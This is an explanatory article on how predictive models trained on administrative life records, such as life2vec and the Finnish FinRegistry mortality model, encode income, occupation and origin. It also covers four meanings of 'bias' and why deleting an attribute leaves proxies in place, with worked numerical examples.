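# Bias in predictive models built on administrative life records

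## Administrative life records, the models built on them, and four meanings of bias

Public authorities record what people earn, who employs them, where they live, when they go into hospital, and where they and their parents were born. In some countries, researchers can link these records across the whole population and train statistical models to estimate how likely each person is to die, have a child, lose a job or claim a benefit fraudulently. These models use facts that also divide societies, above all income, occupation and origin. People who call such a model biased can mean different things, and evidence of one kind of bias is often not evidence of another.

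### Registers and record linkage

An administrative register is a database that a public authority keeps to run a service such as taxation, pensions or hospitals. *Register-based statistics in the Nordic countries* (2007), a handbook that Nordic statisticians wrote for the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), also requires that staff be able to update the entry for each person, building or firm when something changes. Under this definition, an ordinary census file is not a register because nobody updates it after census day.

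The Nordic countries set up central population registers early: Norway in 1964, Sweden in 1967, Denmark in 1968 and Finland in 1969. Each country gave its residents personal identity numbers, which nearly all its other registers on people now use, so a statistician can match a hospital stay to a tax return without guessing from names and addresses. In 1981 Denmark held the world's first census taken entirely from registers, and Finland followed in 1990.

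Linking the records required legal authority as well as the number. Nordic statistics acts entitle the national statistical offices to obtain identifiable records from other authorities and to link them. Once the data are inside a statistical office, staff and researchers may use them only for statistics and research. Linkage is also easier because the state runs most of the tax and social security systems, which makes the records nationwide, and because the public mostly accepts it, though UNECE describes a big public debate in Norway in the 1970s and a more or less continuous one in Sweden since 1970.

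The handbook also suggests that small, homogeneous countries may find this easier, but the Netherlands, with 17.5 million residents, gives reason to doubt that size is decisive. The Dutch route was also different. *Session 5*, a talk by Horlings (2025) to statisticians in Ottawa, began the Dutch story with the "failed census of 1971". Statistics Netherlands, the national statistical office, first tested record linkage in 1996. According to *The System of social statistical datasets of Statistics Netherlands* (Bakker, van Rooijen and van Toor, 2014), it now works from more than fifty registers. Staff match each incoming file by the citizen service number that Dutch authorities use, then replace that number with an anonymous key. The 2001 census, compiled this way, cost about 3 million euros, against an estimated 300 million for a traditional one.

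Linkage can still lose people. Staff can match almost every record in a Dutch file that carries the citizen service number. One hospital discharge file lacked the number, so they had to use details such as date of birth and address, and could uniquely match only 87.6% of the records.

### What the registers hold on income, occupation and origin

Income and occupation data in the registers are mostly by-products of taxes, pensions and benefits. In Finland, researchers can get a person's job and socioeconomic status for every year since 1987, income from work since 2005 and social assistance since 1985, according to *Data Resource Profile* (Viippola, Kuitunen and colleagues, 2023). Danish registers hold each person's total income per calendar year. *Patient characteristics and healthcare utilisation among Danish patients with chronic conditions* explains that one Danish classification infers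 occupational status from the source of a person's income. Dutch job files include wages, hours and whether the contract is permanent.

Agencies tend not to collect information they have no use for. UNECE calls the result the "authorities' view of the world". For example, an employment register may cover employees but not the self-employed, and a population register records a person's legal address, which may not be where they live.

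Origin differs from other entries because statisticians derive it from other fields, using rules that vary. Under Statistics Denmark's *Definition of the concepts of immigrants, descendants and persons of Danish origin* (2024), people are of Danish origin if at least one parent is both a Danish citizen and born in Denmark, wherever they were born themselves. Except for people whose parents are unknown, everyone else is an immigrant if born abroad and a "descendant" if born in Denmark. For example, a person born in Denmark to a French mother and a Danish-born father with German citizenship is a descendant from France.

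Since 2022, Statistics Netherlands has classified residents first by their own birthplace. Under its *CBS introducing new population classification by origin* (2022), foreign-born residents are migrants, and residents born in the country with one or two foreign-born parents are children of migrants. Someone born in Germany whose father is a native-born citizen of the country where the family now lives would be a migrant in the Netherlands but of Danish origin in Denmark. Statistics Netherlands also dropped its division into western and non-western backgrounds, while Statistics Denmark's *Immigrants and their descendants* still offers one. Finnish registers keep country of birth, nationality, mother tongue and date of migration in separate fields, according to *Response Activity in Mixed-Method Survey Data Collection*. A finding about "origin" in one country's model may therefore concern a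 group that another country's registers do not identify.

### Two national models

*Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024) describes life2vec, a model built from the records of 3,252,086 residents of Denmark who were 25 to 70 years old at the end of 2015 and had at least twelve entries in that year's labour data. The model's inputs are labour and hospital records from 2008 to 2015, including income, job code, industry, municipality and diagnoses, plus each person's sex, month and year of birth, and origin status. The researchers rewrote all of these as sentences in an artificial language. The model's main task is to predict death within the four years after 1 January 2016 for the 2,301,993 people in this group who were aged 35 to 65.

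*Deep learning-based prediction of one-year mortality in Finland* (Vabalas, Hartonen and colleagues, 2024) presents the FinRegistry model, which predicts whether a person will die within one year. The model covers 5,364,032 people, nearly the whole Finnish population, and uses 8,620 features (input variables), ranging from diagnoses, operations and drug purchases to pensions, welfare benefits and place of residence.

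### From past records to a score and a decision

Both models learn from people whose later lives the researchers already know. The researchers pick a cut-off date and give the model each person's records from before it. The outcome label is what happened afterwards, in this case death or survival. A model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, 2.9 million of them in the Finnish case, that turns a person's records into an estimate between 0 and 1. A training program compares the estimate with the label and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times across millions of people. If people with low incomes died more often in the training years, and their other records do not account for it, the adjustments will tend to raise the estimates for people with similar incomes, even though nobody wrote a rule that poor people die younger.

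A model can also fit chance patterns in its training data, so researchers test it on people who were not in that data. Vabalas and colleagues trained their model on 70% of their population using deaths in 2018, tuned it on another 10% using deaths in 2019, and tested it on the remaining 20% using deaths in 2020. They also left out the last three months of records before each of those years to keep traces of the outcome out of the inputs.

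The model's estimate is the score. To act on it, someone has to choose a threshold and treat everyone above it differently from everyone below. The table shows 1,000 people, of whom the model flags the 50 with the highest scores. The top row roughly follows the Finnish results, in which the 5% of people with the highest scores accounted for 69.5% of all deaths, and 16.8% of that group died within the year. The split between the other two rows is invented for illustration.

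| Score band | People | Average score | Die within a year | Survive the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (flagged) | 50 | 16% | 8 | 42 |
| Middle | 50 | 4% | 2 | 48 |
| Low | 900 | 0.2% | 2 | 898 |
| All | 1,000 | 1.2% | 12 | 988 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, here 12 deaths in 1,000 people, or 1.2%. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, here 8 of the 12 who die, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, here 42 of 988 survivors, or 4.3%. Even at this low rate, 42 of the 50 flagged people live through the year, because survivors far outnumber those who die. Accuracy is nearly useless for an outcome this rare, because a model that predicted survival for everyone would be right 98.8% of the time.

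Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. If the model also flags the middle band, it catches 10 of the 12 deaths (83%) but flags 90 survivors (9.1%).

The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks people, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random person who has the outcome scores higher than a random person who does not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table contains 12 × 988 = 11,856 pairs of one person who dies and one who survives. Counting a pair as a success if the person who dies is in the higher band, and as half a success if both are in the same band, gives 10,478 successes and an AUC of 0.88. The FinRegistry model, which ranks people by individual scores instead of three coarse bands, reached 0.944. Age and sex alone gave 0.897, so a high AUC for predicting death depends heavily on age.

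A model is calibrated if its predicted frequencies match the observed ones, so that one in ten people scored 10% have the outcome. The scores in the table are calibrated, since the high band averages 16% and 8 of its 50 members die. If every score were halved, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but the high band would average 8% while 16% of its members died. According to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), researchers report calibration less often than ranking measures, although poor calibration can lead doctors to treat too many patients or too few.

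Calibration matters most once someone attaches costs to mistakes. Suppose a missed death costs M and a false alarm costs F. Flagging a person with probability p is worthwhile when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p exceeds F / (F + M). A University of Toronto course page credits Corbett-Davies and colleagues with the general result that a single cut-off on the true probability minimises the total expected cost. Vabalas and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.0089, so a person with a 1% chance of dying was above it. By the formula, that is the best choice only if a missed death is about 111 times as costly as a false alarm. They picked the figure to balance true and false positive rates, by maximising the geometric mean of the true positive rate and one minus the false positive rate, and no costs entered the calculation. That is harmless in a research paper, but an agency that chose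 its cut-off the same way would be taking a position on costs without having discussed it.

### Four meanings of bias

In one sense, a model is biased if its predictions depend on an attribute such as a person's income, occupation or origin. life2vec is biased in this sense. It represents each person as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space. When Savcisens and colleagues tested the effect of moving in the direction that corresponds to high income or a managerial job, the prediction shifted towards survival. The direction for skilled workers had the opposite effect. This may simply reflect real differences in death rates. A model could be biased in this sense alone if it depended on occupation in this way but ranked managers and manual workers equally well, used correct records, and served only to estimate how many hospice beds a region will need.

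Unequal accuracy means that the model makes more or worse mistakes for some groups than for others. Among Finns over 65, the FinRegistry model had an AUC of 0.824 for those with the lowest pensions and 0.874 for those with the highest. Such a gap can arise even when the score does not depend on the attribute. For example, if a score uses only age, two occupations with the same age profile will have the same distribution of scores. But if one of them is dangerous, the score will rank its members less accurately, because more of them die in accidents, which are harder to predict than deaths from disease. The FinRegistry model's average AUC was 0.761 for deaths by accident or violence and 0.939 for deaths from disease. The gap between the occupations would exist even if every record were right and nobody acted on the scores.

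The records can also be wrong. Sweden requires newcomers to register, and they need the identity number to open a bank account, but people who leave have much less reason to report it. Many remain registered as residents, and if they die abroad, the Swedish registers may never show it. *Using population register data and capture-recapture models to estimate over-coverage in Sweden* (Santos, Mussino and colleagues, 2024) found that migrants from Eastern Europe, the Middle East and North Africa were less likely to de-register on leaving than migrants from Western Europe. Earlier research had shown that correcting for people who have left but remain registered considerably changes migrants' death and birth rates. A mortality model trained on the uncorrected registers would underestimate the risk of death for some groups of migrants, and testing it against the same registers would not reveal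 the error.

In that example the faulty records also create a dependence on origin, but faulty records don't always do so. If hospital clerks miscoded one diagnosis in fifty, regardless of the patient, predictions would get slightly worse for everyone, and no group would fare worse than another.

Unfairness in a decision lies in how someone uses the score, and it can arise even when the score itself is sound. Savcisens and colleagues state that automated decisions about individuals are a strictly disallowed use of life2vec. To see why, suppose a bank refused a mortgage to a healthy woman of forty because people with her job code tend to die early. Even if the prediction were well calibrated, she could still reasonably argue that the bank should not hold her colleagues' death rate against her. Similarly, an official could have a fraud score that does not vary with origin, is equally accurate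 for everyone and comes from sound records, but run it only on applicants born abroad. Only those applicants would then face investigation, and no audit of the model would detect the problem.

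## How income, occupation and origin enter a model

A register entry is a row of codes and amounts, but a model can only calculate with numbers. Researchers have to choose how to turn the codes into numbers, and that choice determines how finely the model can distinguish incomes, jobs and origins. life2vec is a useful example because Savcisens and colleagues borrowed their method from language processing and treated each fact in the registers as a word.

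### One person's records in life2vec

In life2vec, each person's record opens with a background sentence of four tokens for sex, birth month, birth year and origin. The model has a vocabulary of 2,043 tokens, but the origin field has only two values, "national" and "international". A barber from Poland, an engineer from Sweden and a refugee from Syria would all get "international". Savcisens and colleagues label the field "country of origin" in their list of inputs, but elsewhere they describe the split as one between people born in Denmark and people born outside it. If birthplace decides, everyone whom Statistics Denmark calls a descendant counts as national, because descendants are born in Denmark.

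Each taxable payment Maria receives then becomes a labour sentence of three to seven tokens. Her payslip for May 2010 might look like this:

| Field | Possible values | Maria's token |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 100 levels | level 34 |
| Job type | 359 | barber |
| Industry | 290 | hairdressing |
| Municipality | 97 | Køge |
| Labour-force status | 35 | employee |

The income levels are quantiles, so they record rank but not the amount in kroner. The top level includes both well-paid executives and billionaires. Other tokens can give the tax bracket, the type of enterprise and the share of the month that the status covers.

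On 24 February 2012 Maria tears a muscle in her lower leg and goes to hospital. The visit adds a health sentence of two or three tokens. One token is the diagnosis, S86, which covers muscle and tendon injuries of the lower leg and is one of 704 categories. In March her labour sentence shows her status as sick leave and her income a few levels lower.

The researchers label every sentence except the background one with the person's age in full years and the number of days since 1 January 2008. For Maria's hospital visit, these are 40 and 1,516. A third marker cycles through A, B and C so that the model can separate events that fall on the same day. A record can hold at most 2,560 tokens. For the about 1% of people who have more, the researchers drop the earliest events but keep the background sentence.

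If Maria receives one payment a month, her eight years of data contain 96 income tokens and a single origin token. Origin can also appear in the labour records, because some labour-force statuses include a modifier such as "foreign student".

### From tokens to numbers

life2vec represents each token by an embedding of 280 numbers, which start out arbitrary. What enters the model for one token is a sum:

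input = E(token) + α · T(age) + β · T(date) + γ · E(marker)

E looks up the embedding of a token or marker, and T converts an age or a date into another list of 280 numbers. The weights α, β and γ start at zero and change during training. Income level 34 therefore enters the model differently when Maria is 38 than when she is 44.

The sums then pass through five layers of a transformer, a type of neural network first developed for text. Each layer replaces the list for every token with a mixture that draws on the lists of other tokens in the record. In the standard version, the weight of token j in the update of token i is proportional to exp(q · k / √d), where q and k are lists of length d that the layer computes from tokens i and j. The layer calculates these weights exactly within a window of 38 neighbouring tokens and approximately over the whole record. By the last layer, the list for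 Maria's income in March 2012 also reflects the sick leave beside it, the injury before it and her job as a barber.

### Pretraining

In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict tokens in a record, without using outcomes such as death. A program picks 30% of the record's tokens at random. It blanks out 80% of those, replaces 10% with random tokens and leaves 10% unchanged. For each picked position, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the program adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the original token.

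Suppose the program hides Maria's income for June 2010. Her income in the months on either side will often be enough to predict it. When it isn't, the best prediction uses her job, industry and municipality, so the program adjusts the model's numbers to reflect what barbers in Køge tend to earn. The program can hide any word except structural markers, so it will sometimes hide "international" and adjust the model to better predict a person's origin from their jobs, pay and address.

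To make the model more stable, the researchers also blanked out the whole background sentence, including sex and origin, for some training records. They imposed no fairness constraints at any stage.

In a second task, the model has to classify each record as intact, reversed or shuffled. The program reverses the order of events in 5% of records, so that Maria's last payslip takes the date of her first, and swaps random pairs of events in another 5%. To classify the records well, the model has to learn something about the usual order of events in a life, for instance that sick leave tends to follow an injury.

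### What the model learns without instruction

Life2vec represents income as 100 levels, each a separate token, and is given no information about their order. After pretraining, Savcisens and colleagues compared the tokens' embeddings by the angle between them and found that the income levels had fallen into order from lowest to highest. The nearest neighbours of level 59, for example, were 58 and 60. This is probably because adjacent levels appear in similar records, since the same person often earns at level 58 one month and 59 the next.

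The job codes also formed clear clusters for managers, professionals, technicians and elementary occupations, which are major groups in the international job classification. The model handles each code as an arbitrary string, so it must have grouped the jobs by what else appears in the records of people who hold them, not by the digits of the codes. Some related tokens from different categories are also close together. For example, the closest tokens to "travel attendant" include "travel consultant" and the aviation industry.

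To check that the layout of the tokens was not an accident of one training run, the researchers trained three copies of the model from different random starting points, on non-overlapping sets of people. They compared the distances between all pairs of tokens in one copy with those in another. The correlations were between 0.66 and 0.67, against about zero for a random arrangement. The broad layout therefore comes from the Danish records, although with correlations of that size individual tokens may still shift between runs.

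The model has a scale of incomes and a rough division of occupations by class, but no outcome yet to connect them to, so this map doesn't show whether a high income is good or bad for anyone.

### Fine-tuning and the person-summary

Fine-tuning makes that connection. Savcisens and colleagues keep the pretrained layers, remove the parts that predicted hidden tokens and event order, and add a new part that predicts one outcome, here death within four years. The model first condenses Maria's record into a person-summary:

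s = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

Each h is the list of numbers that the last layer produced for one of her tokens, and the weights a add up to 1. The model computes these weights, so training can lead it to give more weight to a diagnosis than to a change of municipality. The summary s is again a list of 280 numbers, and a small network turns it into an estimate.

During this stage the researchers freeze the embeddings of the ordinary tokens, so every later task uses the same income scale learned in pretraining. The layers above the embeddings change, and they determine whether a high income raises or lowers the estimate. A person-summary for predicting a change of address would use the same tokens quite differently.

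Deaths are rare at ages 35 to 65, so the researchers resampled the training data until deaths and survivals were about equally common. This helps the model learn from the deaths, but it also inflates the scores, so a score of 0.23 does not mean a 23% chance of dying.

### Removing parts of the records

Savcisens and colleagues also tested which parts of the data the death predictions need. They trained life2vec from scratch on four versions of the records, always for the same population, and compared the results mainly by a corrected Matthews correlation coefficient (C-MCC). The uncorrected coefficient is the correlation between the yes-or-no prediction and the yes-or-no outcome:

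MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of people the model flags correctly and incorrectly, and TN and FN are the numbers it correctly and incorrectly leaves unflagged. A perfect prediction has an MCC of 1, and predicting survival for everyone has an MCC of 0. Flagging the top 50 of the 1,000 people in the earlier example gives an MCC of 0.31. The correction allows for people who emigrated or disappeared from the registers, whose outcomes are unknown. The table also gives the AUL (area under the lift), a ranking measure related to the AUC that allows for unknown outcomes.

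| Records the model used | C-MCC | AUL |
|---|---|---|
| All labour and hospital records | 0.413 | 0.845 |
| Hospital records, plus labour records without industry, sector, position and labour-force status | 0.375 | 0.837 |
| All labour records, no hospital records | 0.319 | 0.809 |
| Labour records without industry, sector, position and labour-force status, no hospital records | 0.278 | 0.782 |

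The 95% intervals around the C-MCC figures are less than 0.02 wide, so random variation in who was in the test set does not explain the gaps. The intervals do not account for variation between training runs.

Removing the four employment fields lowers the model's score by about 0.04, whether or not the model has hospital records. Removing the hospital records lowers it by more than twice as much. The employment fields therefore add information about the risk of death beyond what a person's income, municipality, background and diagnoses provide. How much they add depends on the measure. When the model has hospital records, removing the employment fields lowers the AUL by only 0.008.

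The test does not show how much of this comes from occupation, because it removes job type together with industry, sector and labour-force status. Labour-force status can reveal a lot about health. Sick leave, for example, appears in the labour records even in the version without hospital records. In one person's record that the researchers examined token by token, sick leave raised the estimated probability of death, while an industry code for manufacturing lowered it. The test removes both tokens together. Removing only the 359 job types would give a better idea of how much occupation contributes.

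Even that version would measure only what job codes add to everything else. All four versions keep income, which can partly stand in for the job code because barbers and surgeons earn different amounts. They all keep origin too, so the test cannot estimate what either income or origin adds. A loss of accuracy across the population also does not show how much Maria's own score depends on her being a barber.

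### Tables and decision trees

The older and still common method is a table with one row per person and one column per fact. Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *The Book of Life approach*, show what this loses with the example of a man who leaves Amsterdam for Leeuwarden and returns less than six months later. His three spells of residence fit into one row only if someone chooses what to keep, such as the current municipality or the number of moves, and the full history cannot be recovered from the table. Income raises the same problem. Someone who spent eight years at income level 40 has the same average as someone who fell from level 60 to level 20 halfway through the same period.

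Researchers often fit decision trees to such tables. A tree splits people by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether their income is below some amount and then whether they are over 55. Gradient boosting adds many small trees in turn, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. These models can use an attribute directly only if the table has a column for it.

Choosing columns can remove an attribute without anyone intending it. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared their model with boosted trees built on a German survey that records people's occupations by name. The trees' columns included sex, age, latest income and counts of 20 types of event, such as starting a job or marrying, but not occupation. In these columns, a surgeon and a cleaner who had each started two jobs would differ only through their income and the rest of their history.

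Losing detail in this way does not necessarily make predictions worse. In a Dutch contest to predict births, boosted trees did slightly better than a life2vec-style transformer (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*).

### Records written out as text

Another approach is to write the records in ordinary language and use a model already trained on general text. Verhagen and colleagues did this with Dutch registers, producing over 100 million "books of life" of about three pages each for 4 million people. Stark, Sopasakis and colleagues (2025), in *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility*, did the same with records from 2001 to 2013 for 6.9 million people in Sweden.

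The Swedish researchers used descriptions in words for a practical reason: official codes change, and a model that treats each code as a separate symbol cannot match an old code to a new one with nearly the same meaning. Sweden's 2007 revision of its industry classification, for example, put network operation, broadcasting and cable television, which previously had separate codes, under wired telecommunications. Descriptions in words stay comparable across the revision.

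A program converts the codes to text in three steps. It looks up each code in the list for the right year, so that occupation 4120 becomes "financial assistant" and industry 6910 becomes "accounting and bookkeeping". It then attaches the labels to the person and joins them into sentences, such as "the person works as a financial assistant in accounting and bookkeeping". The text starts with a full profile and afterwards includes only changes, such as a move from Halmstad to Göteborg. Income enters as a percentile with its main source. The variables do not include country of birth.

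Stark and colleagues used these texts to predict who would move to another municipality between 2013 and 2017, which 13.6% of people did. They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of flagged people who really move as the threshold for flagging changes. Random guessing would score 0.136. A simple model based on weighted counts of words and word pairs scored 0.409, and Qwen3, a small language model pretrained on general text, scored 0.467. DistilBERT, another pretrained model, scored only 0.417 after full retraining. Knowledge of language therefore helped some models somewhat on this measure, but Qwen3 and the word-count model tied at 0.732 on balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of movers and non-movers that a model classifies correctly.

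Representing occupation as text affects where a model gets the occupation's meaning, as well as its accuracy. In life2vec, the token for barbers starts with no meaning and acquires one from the records of Danish barbers. A language model already has associations with the word "barber" from its training text, including ideas about who barbers are and what they earn.

### Italian social-security careers

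*Life Sequence Transformer* (Cabezas and Montorsi, 2025) uses an artificial language like life2vec's, but its model generates careers instead of summarising them. Cabezas and Montorsi use it to simulate how a working life might have gone differently. The data come from INPS, the Italian social-security institute, and cover 1,652,877 people between 1990 and 2015.

The INPS records include private employees, the self-employed, pensioners and people on benefits. They leave out all undeclared work and the roughly 3.5 million public employees, who work mostly in schools and health care. Among other exclusions, the researchers removed people whose records covered less than half of their potential working lives. People with broken or partly undeclared careers are therefore less likely to be in the training data.

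Income again has 100 levels, this time based on inflation-adjusted monthly income. Occupation is much coarser than in life2vec, with 11 work titles such as workman, clerk and senior manager, though there are 280 sector codes. Origin is a little finer, with five values for the area of Italy a person was born in and a sixth for people born abroad, who make up 11% of the sample.

Cabezas and Montorsi's model predicts each token from the ones before it, so the order of tokens matters. They placed income ahead of sector because they were more interested in how income informs the choice of sector than in the reverse. When the model generates a new record, the sector can depend on the income just generated, but the income cannot depend on a sector that comes later. Pretraining in life2vec has no such direction, because the model predicts a hidden income from the tokens on both sides of it.

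They also tried two ways of supplying sex, birth date and birth area. One version put these facts at the start of the sequence, so they became more distant as work records accumulated. Another processed them separately and made them available to the model throughout the career. The second design did better on tasks where background mattered over the long run, such as predicting retirement ages. How much origin influences predictions about the same career can thus depend on an engineering decision unrelated to fairness.

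### LifeSentence and the reproduction of known inequalities

LifeSentence, Liu and colleagues' model, also works with text but uses a survey instead of registers. The survey, the German Socio-Economic Panel, interviews the same people year after year. The model covers 65,606 of them, about a fiftieth of the life2vec population. The researchers wrote each event as a short record with an occupation name, school certificate or diagnosis, then fine-tuned Mistral Small 3.1, a general language model with 24 billion parameters, on 18 tasks. LifeSentence correctly predicted both the type of a person's next event and their age at the time in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for boosted trees.

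The models receive income, occupation and origin in quite different forms:

| Model | Income | Occupation | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| life2vec | 100 levels, on labour records | 359 job types | National or international |
| Swedish register texts | Percentile and main source, in words | Occupation name | Not included |
| Life Sequence Transformer | 100 levels, on each income record | 11 work titles | Five Italian areas or foreign-born |
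| LifeSentence | Yearly amount | Occupation name and seniority | Not among the listed inputs |
| Boosted trees in the LifeSentence study | Latest amount | No column | No column |

In one of the 18 tasks, LifeSentence receives a person's events, age and gender and fills in their income for each year. Liu and colleagues averaged these incomes and found well-known inequalities. College graduates' incomes rose more steeply than other people's, and the gap widened with age. Men earned more than women. After the birth of a child, men's incomes kept rising while women's dropped at once and recovered slowly over the next ten years, a pattern that economists call the motherhood penalty.

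Liu and colleagues stress that nobody gave the model a rule linking gender or education to pay. LifeSentence didn't need one, just as a mortality model needs no rule that poor people die younger, because the researchers trained it on the real incomes of tens of thousands of Germans, and those incomes contain all three gaps. A model given people's gender and events that failed to reproduce the gaps would predict those incomes poorly.

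The source of the gaps is harder to identify in LifeSentence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the gender gap may come partly from stereotypes in Mistral's training text. Comparing LifeSentence with a model trained only on the survey would help to separate the two sources, but their comparison models predict only the next event and its timing, not income. By contrast, life2vec's tokens had no meaning before training, so any link the model makes between women and low pay can only have come from the Danish records.

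## Why deleting an attribute does not remove its influence

The simplest response to a model that depends on origin is to delete the origin field and retrain the model. Computer scientists call this "fairness through unawareness". According to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), it fails because other fields hold the same information. A field that carries information about an attribute the model is not given is called a proxy. Several fields that each reveal little can together act as a proxy.

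### Three weak clues to a birthplace

As an illustration with invented numbers, take 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 (10%) are foreign-born. The registers contain three facts that are more common among them:

| Recorded fact | Foreign-born who have it | Native-born who have it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in a certain municipality | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Works in a certain industry | 30% | 10% | 3 |
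| Has a temporary job | 25% | 10% | 2.5 |

Suppose the three facts are independent within each group, so that knowing a foreign-born person's municipality doesn't help predict their industry. Then 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 3% of the 1,000 foreign-born people have all three, which is 30 people. Among the 9,000 native-born people, 0.1% have all three, which is 9 people. Of the 39 people with all three facts, 30 are foreign-born, or about 77%.

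The same result follows from Bayes' rule. The odds of foreign birth start at 1 to 9, and each fact multiplies them by its ratio:

(1/9) × 4 × 3 × 2.5 = 3.33, or a probability of 3.33/4.33 ≈ 77%

Adding the facts one at a time raises the probability from 10% to 31%, then 57%, then 77%. These figures assume the facts are independent. If temporary jobs were more common among the foreign-born only because that industry offers them, the third fact would add nothing once the industry was known, and the probability would stay at 57%.

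Checking one field at a time could miss this combination. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes that lenders search each field for values that are far more common in a protected group, and uses a ratio of 19 as an illustrative limit. The three facts would each pass, with ratios of 4, 3 and 2.5, although their combined ratio is 30.

### How the weight moves to another variable

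A model doesn't have to work out anyone's birthplace for the deleted attribute to affect its scores. Suppose the extra risk of some outcome, above a common base level, is

risk = a·x + b·s

where x is 1 for people who live in a certain district and s is 1 for people who are foreign-born. Let a = 0.02 and b = 0.10, again invented for illustration. Living in the district adds 2 percentage points of risk and foreign birth adds 10. Suppose also that 55% of the district's residents are foreign-born, against 5% elsewhere. Then s rises on average by γ = 0.5 when x goes from 0 to 1:

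s = 0.05 + γx + u

The term u is individual variation that averages zero in both places. Substituting this into the first equation gives

risk = (a + bγ)·x + 0.05b + bu

A model trained without the deleted attribute s can learn only a combined weight on the district x, which is 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.07. The district therefore appears to add 7 percentage points of risk, although 5 of them come from s. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

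| Person | Extra risk with s in the model | Extra risk after deleting s |
|---|---|---|
| Native-born, lives elsewhere | 0 points | 0.5 points |
| Native-born, lives in the district | 2 points | 7.5 points |
| Foreign-born, lives elsewhere | 10 points | 0.5 points |
| Foreign-born, lives in the district | 12 points | 7.5 points |

If a tenth of the population lives in the district, deleting the attribute cuts the average gap between foreign-born and native-born people by about two-thirds, from 11 points to 3.5. But it also raises the scores of the district's native-born residents by 5.5 points because of who their neighbours are. The closer γ is to 1, the less deletion achieves. If x and s were unrelated, the weight on x would stay at 0.02.

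A neural network has no single weight on x to correct this way, but training it has the same effect, because training favors any use of the remaining inputs that reduces the error.

### Where registers record origin more than once

The life2vec inputs include several likely proxies for origin, such as municipality, industry and job type. They also include 58 labour-force status modifiers, one of which is "foreign student". Deleting the origin token but keeping these modifiers would leave explicit information about origin in some people's records.

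The start of a record can also suggest that a person was born abroad. A person who moved to Denmark at 36 in 2012 may have no labour or hospital records from 2008 to 2011. Most people of that age who have always lived in Denmark would have some, since the labour data cover benefits as well as wages. But a Danish-born person who spent those years abroad would have the same gap. *A capture-recapture hidden Markov model framework for register-based inference* (2026) describes ten Swedish registers that also capture activity only while a person is in the country, and applies them to foreign-born residents who first arrived as adults.

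Deleting the column for a person's migration status would do little to remove its influence in the Dutch data that Sivak and colleagues supplied for their birth-prediction contest. The same table also gives the migration status of the person's parents, another gives migration dates, and a third lists past and current addresses with the date of each registration.

Relationships can also carry information about people. *Population-Scale Network Embeddings Expose Educational Divides in Network Structure* (2025) used Dutch registers to represent each resident only by the social contexts they share with others. The embeddings still reflected educational divides.

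life2vec also learned to predict without the origin token, because Savcisens and colleagues blanked out the background sentence in some training records. If an auditor blanked out the origin token and the scores hardly changed, this could mean that origin doesn't matter to the prediction, or that the model had learned to get the same information elsewhere.

Birth date, which the background sentence also includes, has an almost exact substitute because the researchers left the age label on each event. If someone's age changes from 39 to 40 between their April and May payslips, their birthday falls between those two dates. The researchers also added noise by shifting some dates by up to five days, but this blurs the birthday only slightly.

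### Deleting race and religion from Bristol's data

Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, tested the effect of deleting attributes using public data from Bristol, England. They trained models to predict the number of crimes per 1,000 residents in each of the city's 34 wards (voting districts). The 2,481 rows cover 2016 to 2022. The inputs included local jobs, pupils' absences, free school meals, youth offending, and each ward's racial and religious make-up in the 2021 census.

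The study compared four models: a neural network, a decision tree and two methods that combine many trees. For each of twelve racial and religious groups, the researchers divided the wards into those with a high share of that group and those with a low share. They measured the gap between the average prediction errors in the two sets. The table shows some of these gaps, in crimes per 1,000 residents, for the neural network trained on a random 80% of the rows and tested on the rest.

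| Group whose share divides the wards | Gap with race and religion as inputs | Gap without them |
|---|---|---|
| Hindu | 13.86 | 12.62 |
| Chinese | 13.43 | 13.50 |
| Caribbean | 7.11 | 5.01 |
| White | 2.52 | 0.64 |
| African | 0.04 | 0.46 |

Deleting the attribute narrowed the gap for eight of the twelve groups and widened it for four. Bo and colleagues call the differences slight, which is true of the two largest gaps, but the gap fell by three-quarters for White residents and by about 30% for Caribbean residents.

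They attribute the remaining gaps to proxies, since the data on pupils and jobs indirectly reflect race and religion. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it. An error gap measures unequal accuracy, which can exist without any proxy, for instance because crime in some wards is harder to predict. The Chinese figure looks especially vulnerable to this problem because wards were split into "high" and "low" at the midpoint between the smallest and largest shares. In most wards fewer than 1% of residents are Chinese, but in Central ward 7.6% are, so the "high" set may contain little more than Central. A city centre has many visitors, so its crime rate per resident could be hard to predict regardless of who lives there.

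Bo and colleagues also tried four standard ways to reduce the gaps:

- duplicating rows from the smaller set of wards
- creating artificial rows by blending existing ones
- adding random noise to duplicated rows
- giving rows from the smaller set more weight in training

A method counted as effective if it cut the gap by more than 25%. Only nine of 128 combinations of group, model, method and data split met this threshold. Six of these used the random split. The other three used a more realistic test, in which the models trained on data from 2016 to 2021 and predicted 2022. In that test, adding noise increased the neural network's gap for wards with many Chinese residents from 13.23 to 24.39.

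The researchers' explanation is that government data change over time. Between 2016 and 2022, 57.6% of the input variables shifted significantly. The government changed the rules on free school meals in 2018, and the pandemic lockdowns reduced crime. The census figures, by contrast, come from a single year.

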